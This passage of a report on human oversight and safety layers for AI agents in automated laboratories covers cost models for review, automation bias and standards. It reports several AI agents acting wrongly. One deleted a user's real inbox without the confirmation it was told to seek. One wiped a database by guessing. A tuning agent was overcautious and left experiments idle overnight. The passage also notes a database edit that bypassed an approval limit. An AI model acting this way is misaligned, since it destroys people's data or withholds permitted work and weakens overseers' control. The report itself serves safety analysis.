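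Engineers can use that result to add a margin. If they know that unmodelled reactions contribute at most 5 °C a minute, they can subtract 5 from the permitted heating, which gives 2.6 at 76 °C and keeps the vessel below 80 °C. Raising γ to 2 would also shrink the overshoot, to 2.5 °C. But the filter would not reduce a request for 12 until the vessel reached about 77 °C, so a heater that responds slowly could still cause an overshoot.

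These remedies need an upper bound on the missing heat, and a real reaction may not have a useful one. Suppose the reaction adds 5 °C a minute at 80 °C, and that rate doubles with every further 10 °C. Under the original filter, the vessel then never settles at a steady temperature. It keeps warming by at least 4.5 °C a minute, even if the filter can command as much cooling as its formula requires. A separate cutout that switches off the heater at 82 °C would still stop the runaway, because at that temperature the vessel loses slightly more heat than the reaction produces, but a cutout at 85 °C would act too late.

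The filter's guarantee is therefore only as reliable as its causal model of the vessel. The guarantee requires causal knowledge from the people who write the filter's equation, but not from the planner. Even for the plain cutout, which contains no equation, someone has to work out that 82 °C is low enough. For a new reaction, that figure has to come from a measurement such as the small insulated test described earlier.

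### What the limits leave open

The most obvious gap in external limits is hazards that nobody has listed. Any rulebook written before the explosion at T2 Laboratories would have omitted the second reaction. Liu and colleagues note that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

Steps that are safe individually can be dangerous together. A driver that only limits each addition to 5 millilitres will allow three additions that overflow a 10-millilitre vial. RABIT and LabGuard track what each container holds, and *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a similar gate that checks each action against the progress of the experiment. But the possible combinations soon become too numerous to list. A compatibility table for 50 chemicals needs 1,225 entries to cover every pair and another 19,600 to cover every group of three. Differences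 in temperature, concentration and order of mixing add still more combinations.

Sensors can also fail. If the thermometer in the heated vessel reads 5 °C low, the filter lets the true temperature settle at 84 °C, even if its equation is perfect. Penkov and colleagues' agent received an out-of-date reading from a power supply, so it could not detect that the machine had failed to create the required plasma. Some facts, such as which vial is where, have no sensor, so Möller and colleagues' system does not start the chemistry until a technician on site has certified them.

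Blocking a command doesn't necessarily leave the laboratory in a safe state. Wattoo and colleagues warn that a robot arm that stops while holding a volatile substance is a hazard to anyone who bumps into it. In the mirror machine, a pause after a fault did not close any valves or stop any gas, because nobody had defined what the machine should do while it waited. A full abort took about 30 seconds.

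An experiment can also fail while every machine stays within its limits. Penkov and colleagues describe three cases that passed all their checks:

- The machine ran a complete recipe on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass.
- Two mirrors came out with layers that repeated every 8.2 nanometres instead of 6.85, because the machine deposited carbon about 30% faster than the laboratory's records said.
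- The ruthenium layer underneath was about 13 nanometres thick instead of 19.7.

The recipe for the two mirrors had passed validation without warnings. The researchers found the problems by measuring the results. Given the measurements, the agent corrected its recipe, and the error in the repeat distance fell from 20% to 2.3% and then to 0.8%. Repeated attempts were possible because each one used up only a piece of glass and some machine time.

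### Independent layers, and learned components in them

Every protection has gaps, so chemical plants use several and require them to fail independently. Suppose one run in 100 produces a dangerous command, a software filter misses one in 10 of those, and a separate interlock misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through about once in 100,000 runs. But if both protections rely on the same thermometer, and it is wrong 2% of the time, one gets through about once in 5,000 runs, and a better filter would hardly change that.

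IEC 61511 is the main standard for such protections in the process industries. According to the *Functional Safety Podcast* from Kenexis, a safety consultancy, engineers applying the standard may claim that a plant's ordinary control system reduces a risk by at most a factor of 10, and they may count it no more than twice in the analysis of any one accident. They also have to show that the layers of protection are independent and assess what could disable several at once. A spare controller on standby doesn't count as redundancy.

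By these rules, most of the protections described above would earn modest credit. The mirror machine's access keys, permission checks and recipe interlocks all sit in the application that runs the recipes. One fault there could disable them all, so an assessor would probably treat them as a single layer. *Safe-SDL*'s filter has the same weakness if it shares a computer and sensors with the planner. *Safe-SDL* also lacks a test record. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026), which proposes *Safe-SDL* as its gate, lists systematic validation of hardware and safety as future work.

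Current standards don't rule out learned components in protective layers, but they provide no settled way to approve them. IEC 61511 predates today's agents. Its 2016 edition requires verification and change control for safety programs, according to iTeh Standards. A language model that its supplier updates without notice would have trouble meeting the change control requirement. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, gives international guidance specific to AI. It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). But Nemko, a testing company, notes that it is a technical report, which offers advice and sets no requirements.

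A more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow. The British standards body BSI says it has the same scope. The specification's third part, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

For now, a laboratory can justify a conventional safety function around an AI-controlled machine much more easily than a learned one. For the heated vessel, the conventional function could be a cutout with its own thermometer and switch in the heater's power line. Engineers can test it by warming the thermometer and checking that the switch opens, and the result stays valid whichever model plans the experiment. To use a learned model in the same role, the laboratory would have to show that the model recognises dangerous states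 that are rare or missing in its training data.

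## Which steps need a person, and what does human review catch?

A person should review a step before it runs if a mistake would be expensive or permanent and the reviewer has a realistic chance of noticing it. Reviewers catch most when they know something the agent doesn't, for example because they can see the bench or have worked with the equipment for years. They catch less when they routinely check long series of mostly correct steps, and they can't help when harm follows faster than a person can react.

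### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that a step is harmful, *q* the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* the loss if the harmful step goes ahead, and *c* the cost of the review. On average, the review is worth its cost if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches half of all harmful steps. If a step has a 0.1% chance of destroying $700,000 of equipment, roughly the value of QuEra's laser testbed, a review prevents an expected loss of $350, well above its cost. If a step has a 5% chance of spoiling a $100 plate, a review prevents an expected loss of only $2.50 and isn't worth its cost, even though the mistake is fifty times as likely.

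No value of *p* would justify reviewing the plate, because even if the step were certain to fail, the review would save $50 on average, which is what it costs. For the equipment, review pays unless *p* is below about 1 in 7,000. By the 3/*n* rule, a laboratory would need about 21,000 clean runs under the same conditions to show that *p* is that low. The reviewer's skill also matters little for the equipment, because at a 0.1% risk the review pays even if the reviewer notices only one harmful step in 14.

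Reviewers also stop steps that would have been fine. If they hold up a share *f* of harmless steps and each delay costs *D*, the condition becomes

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*.

If reviewers hold up 2% of harmless steps, at a cost of $1,000 each, a review effectively costs about $70 instead of $50. An injury has no agreed price, so a laboratory may prefer to exclude injuries from this calculation and require a review of every step that could cause one.

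The least reliable number in the rule is *p*, because it often has to come from the model whose judgement is in doubt. In the *LABSHIELD* tests, GPT-5.2 rated about a third of the moderate- and high-risk tasks as safer than they were. If an agent puts the risk to the $700,000 equipment at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the review seems to be worth only $35, and the agent goes ahead without asking.

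*L* doesn't have this problem. People can list in advance which devices, samples and materials they can't risk losing, and software can hold any command that affects them, however safe the agent rates it. Two groups in quantum physics sort actions this way. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for trapped-ion experiments that specifies, for each operation, whether a person must authorise it or the agent may decide. QuEra keeps written rules on what needs human approval next to its control code, and the rules are stricter for code closer to the hardware.

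A written rule is not enough if the agent can ignore it. Goldman (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told her agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted her real inbox without asking, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. A laboratory would need to enforce the same instruction with a program between the agent and the instrument that blocks the command until a person approves it.

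### The value of waiting

The rule compares going ahead with and without a review. Before an irreversible step, a third option is often to wait and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision can't be undone and more information is coming, being able to decide later has a value of its own, even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose a laboratory has the last portion of a patient's biopsy, and a successful test on it is worth $10,000. The agent's protocol has a 90% chance of working and otherwise destroys the sample. Running it immediately is worth $9,000 on average. For $300, the laboratory could first try the protocol on similar tissue, which would show whether it works and let someone correct it if it doesn't. That raises the average value after costs to $9,700. A $50 review that catches half of all faulty protocols would raise it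 only to $9,450.

If the laboratory could replace the sample for $100, it should skip the trial. After a failure, it could pay $100 and try again, so running the protocol without a trial would be worth about $9,990. The only difference between the two cases is whether the laboratory can try again, since the protocol and its 10% failure rate are the same.

Waiting is useful only if the laboratory learns something in the meantime and can still go ahead afterward. If the biopsy loses a tenth of its value during the delay, the trial leaves the laboratory with about $8,700, less than it would get by going ahead. Pausing can also be more dangerous than continuing, as with the robot arm that stops while holding a volatile substance. If an agent has to wait for a person, someone therefore has to work out beforehand how it can wait safely at each kind of step.

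### Four ways to involve a person

A laboratory can ask a person to approve each step, a whole plan, or a budget and a set of limits. It can also let the agent work while someone watches and can stop it. *Safe-SDL* ranks laboratories on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, and most of these arrangements match one of its levels:

| Form of review | What the person decides | Nearest *Safe-SDL* level | Main weakness |
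|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | Whether this command may run | 1 (assisted) | Slow, and invites approval by reflex |
| Approval of a plan | Whether this protocol may run | None specifically | Results can make the plan out of date |
| Approval of a budget and limits | What the agent may use and change | 3 (bounded autonomy) | Nobody reviews choices within the limits |
| Monitoring with a stop button | When to interrupt | 2 (human on the loop) | Depends on attention and speed |

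At Level 0 the AI only advises. At Level 4 it works for long periods with occasional human checks. Level 5 is full autonomy, a theoretical end point that *Safe-SDL* considers out of reach for present systems.

Having a person approve every step soon becomes impractical. AutoDNA's storage run took 11,382 hardware operations. At one minute per approval, a person would have spent about 190 hours reviewing a run that lasted 203.5 hours. At $50 per review, the total cost would have been about $569,000. Nearly all of that effort would have gone into checking routine liquid transfers.

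Approving a whole plan takes far less time than approving each step, and it lets the reviewer notice steps that are safe individually but dangerous together. *Safe-SDL* recommends the approach of a control framework called Osprey, which shows a person the complete plan before any hardware moves, including what each step depends on, what it will use up and the system's estimate of its safety. However, an agent that learns from its results will have reason to change the plan. The laboratory then has to ask for approval again or let the agent make some changes by itself, which amounts to approving limits on what the agent may do.

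With limits, the agent's mistakes can build up between one human check and the next. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, raises this problem for pharmaceutical research, where a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision. If the mistakes only waste time and material, a laboratory can calculate how often to check. Suppose a check costs *r* and always finds the error, each step has a chance *e* of introducing one, and every step after an error wastes *w*. An error then goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, and the cheapest interval is

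*k* = √(2*r*/(*ew*)) steps.

For a $50 check, a 1% error rate and $10 wasted per step, the formula gives about 32 steps. It doesn't apply to a step that could destroy the sample, because a check afterwards comes too late.

It is also difficult to assign one level of autonomy to a whole laboratory, because the same agent may sensibly choose the next well on a plate by itself but need a signature before it touches a biopsy. *Safe-SDL* allows for this to some extent, since at intermediate levels the system hands over to a person when it nears the edge of its permitted domain or meets something new. But the system has to recognise that the situation is new, which is harder than checking whether an item is on a list of valuable ones.

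### A night without messages in Toronto

The University of Toronto experiment is a detailed example of approving a budget and limits. In it, software refused or deferred 12 of an agent's 465 tool calls. Liu and colleagues, who published the experiment in November 2026, wanted to know which of six oxidant systems best turns a simple compound, p-toluidine, into an azo dye. People prepared 28 wells by hand, 24 with different oxidants and amounts and four as controls. The agent had to choose which wells to measure, interpret the results and rank the oxidants. The instrument was an LC-MS, which separates a mixture and then weighs its molecules.

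Before the main series of measurements, the researcher saw a card listing the objective, permitted wells, measuring method and maximum number of injections, and could approve or reject it. One approval covered the whole series. A separate switch let the agent act on the instrument, and the researcher could turn the switch off at any time.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher was still setting up. When the software blocked an injection because the switch was off, the agent posted its request in the shared workspace and left the decision to the researcher. The agent later worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from any researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

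Leaving the agent unattended was reasonable under the escalation rule because each injection normally used only 0.2 microlitres of a finished sample and some instrument time, and the agent could not start a new reaction, choose an unregistered sample or exceed its budget. The long unattended period is good evidence that the arrangement works for measurements, but weaker evidence for letting an agent decide which reactions to run. Liu and colleagues propose letting the agent select reactions as a next step, with an operator or approved automation preparing each one.

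People reviewed the conclusion more closely than the individual steps. Three organic chemists independently examined the evidence that the agent had identified the right product, and the team made a pure sample of the dye for comparison. Both checks supported the agent's identification. Potassium permanganate gave the most product signal, and the best wells of the next three oxidants gave only about 7% to 8% as much. The agent also caught a likely fault in the human work. It flagged two wells as possible failed transfers of samples that people had filtered and moved by hand, and neither well gave usable data.

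The database edit that raised the injection limit without the approval step turned out to be unnecessary. The researcher had wanted every well measured, but the agent used exactly 20 injections, the original limit. A laboratory can expect requests like the researcher's in any long experiment, and people will work around the approval process if it has no way to handle them.

The size of the budget may also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues later had the agent choose wells again in a simulation that returned the stored measurements. With tight budgets, it typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With enough injections for the whole plate, it went through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. The generous budget was run only once, so this is only tentative evidence, but a reviewer who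 adds a few spare injections to be safe may also change how the agent chooses wells.

Nobody used the emergency stop during the experiment. It is designed to block new submissions and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases it, but it lets an injection already on the instrument finish. That is harmless when an injection takes a few minutes, but the same design would be a poor safeguard on a reactor, where the step already under way is usually the dangerous one. Pressing the button once during a harmless run would show whether it works.

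### Acting alone, asking first and waiting all night

Partners in Anthropic's preview of the Model Hardware Standard, published in August 2026, divided decisions between people and agents in different ways. At Carnegie Mellon, the team first created six faults on purpose: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that didn't respond and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before anything moved. This is a good start, but a system that missed a third of such faults would still block all six about 9% of the time.

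The agent then ran the dose-response experiment in which it threw away a plate and halved the top concentration because the fitted curve had an *R*² below 0.9. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* stresses that no person took part in the decision. The team had designed the system to work that way. The article separates three permissions that the agent had received together: to judge whether a result is good enough, to use another plate, and to change the experiment.

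Another plate of dye costs little, so nobody needed to approve it. Changing the experiment deserves more thought because it can lead to a wrong conclusion. An agent that repeats an experiment whenever the curve looks poor, and stops when it looks good, will sometimes keep a curve that fits well by luck. Here the agent had a sound reason, since the strongest doses had saturated the reading. A laboratory could let an agent make this change without approval but require it to keep the rejected data, so a person can later see how many attempts came before the good one.

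At the University of Washington, an agent watched a reaction that copies DNA in repeated cycles of heating and cooling. Anthropic says simply that the agent halted the procedure at the right moment. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives a fuller account, in which the researcher decides whether to stop. The agent does the tedious work of watching the curve, and when it recognises the pattern, it asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent ends the reaction and holds the instrument at 4 °C.

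This arrangement needs a rule for what happens if the researcher doesn't answer, because the cycles continue in the meantime. Stopping is probably the better default. A laboratory can usually run a few more cycles on a reaction that ended early, but it can't reverse the copying errors and by-products that build up in one that ran too long.

QuEra's agent lost experiment time by asking for approval too often. It stopped for confirmation before any action it considered even slightly risky, and experiments sometimes sat idle all night because nobody was there to reply. noze quotes the team's view that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". That seems right for $0.7 million of equipment, but the lost time matters. The agent ran 363 tuning experiments in one unattended stretch of 16 hours, so an eight-hour pause at that pace would mean about 180 fewer experiments.

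The agent decided which actions were risky enough to ask about, so its caution also reflected an estimate of *p*. It happened to err on the safe side. The laboratory could reduce the delays by approving a list of routine adjustments in advance and giving the agent other work while it waits for an answer.

In its own account, QuEra says that people set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof, but it doesn't mention the pauses. Since the agent ran hundreds of rounds overnight with nobody there, much of that review must have come afterwards. The review was still useful because the specialist who steered the agent away from wrong ideas understood the laser as a physical object, while the agent had only its instrument readings. The operator who found Google's pipetting fault had a similar advantage because they had watched the video of the plate.

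### How much do reviewers notice?

The value of 0.5 for *q* was only an assumption. Psychologists have measured how often people notice a machine's mistakes, mostly in aviation and medicine, and the results depend heavily on the conditions.

People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have the evidence to reject it, which is known as automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

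Comparing aided and unaided people isolates the computer's effect better. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually announced important events. When the aid failed to announce one, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found a smaller effect among clinicians, whose risk of a wrong decision rose by 26% when their software gave wrong advice (95% interval 11% to 44%).

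Rare errors are harder to spot than common ones. In a 2005 search task modelled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the escalation rule, *q* therefore tends to fall as *p* falls, so a reviewer tends to be less effective when the agent is safer.

Attention also fades with time. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. *Safe-SDL* warns that streams of routine data similarly wear down operators' attention, and it recommends displays that highlight anomalies and decisions and hide the rest. This makes sense as long as something other than the agent decides what counts as an anomaly, because otherwise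 the display will hide the errors the agent missed.

None of these experiments involved a chemist reviewing an agent's protocol, so the percentages don't apply directly. A reviewer with ten minutes for one plan may do much better than someone scanning hundreds of images. But the effects are consistent enough in direction that 0.5 looks optimistic for a person who approves fifty nearly identical requests a day.

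A laboratory can measure *q* by adding faulty plans to the reviewer's queue and using software to block them from running. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50, *q* is about 0.8 for faults of that kind. These tests also mean the reviewer sees faulty plans more often. If one real plan in 1,000 is dangerous and the laboratory adds one faulty plan for every 20 real ones, about 5% of the plans in the queue are faulty instead of 0.1%.

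The order in which a reviewer sees information may also matter. Osprey includes its own safety assessment and a measure of its confidence with its plans. These help a reviewer check the reasoning, but suggestions of this kind also misled the radiologists. A reviewer could write down the two or three most dangerous steps before opening the agent's assessment, then resolve any differences before approving the plan.

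### When there is no time to react

A stop button can prevent harm only if, after the first warning, there is enough time for a person to notice, decide and act, and for the equipment to respond. In the earlier example of a heat-releasing reaction in a wide vessel, the mixture takes about 14 minutes to go from 40 to 50 °C and another 7 to reach 60 °C. If a researcher at home needs 10 minutes to wake up, log in and start emergency cooling, an alarm at 40 °C comes early enough to keep the mixture below 60 °C. An alarm at 50 °C comes too late for that researcher, but leaves plenty of time for someone standing next to the vessel.

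Many events allow far less time than that. Once the second reaction at T2 Laboratories had begun, it heated the mixture by about 1,300 °C per minute, or more than 20 °C per second. The forecast of a tearing instability at DIII-D came about 300 milliseconds ahead, barely enough time for a person to press a button they were already touching. The command described in Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* also ran too quickly for anyone to have read and understood it, so Ticong recommends that an agent's irreversible actions wait for human approval.

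People have to review fast processes in advance. They can read the program that will make the decisions, test it with deliberate faults and choose the conditions under which an interlock cuts the power. QuEra's engineers, for example, can inspect the finished laser recovery script before it has to respond to a fault within seconds.
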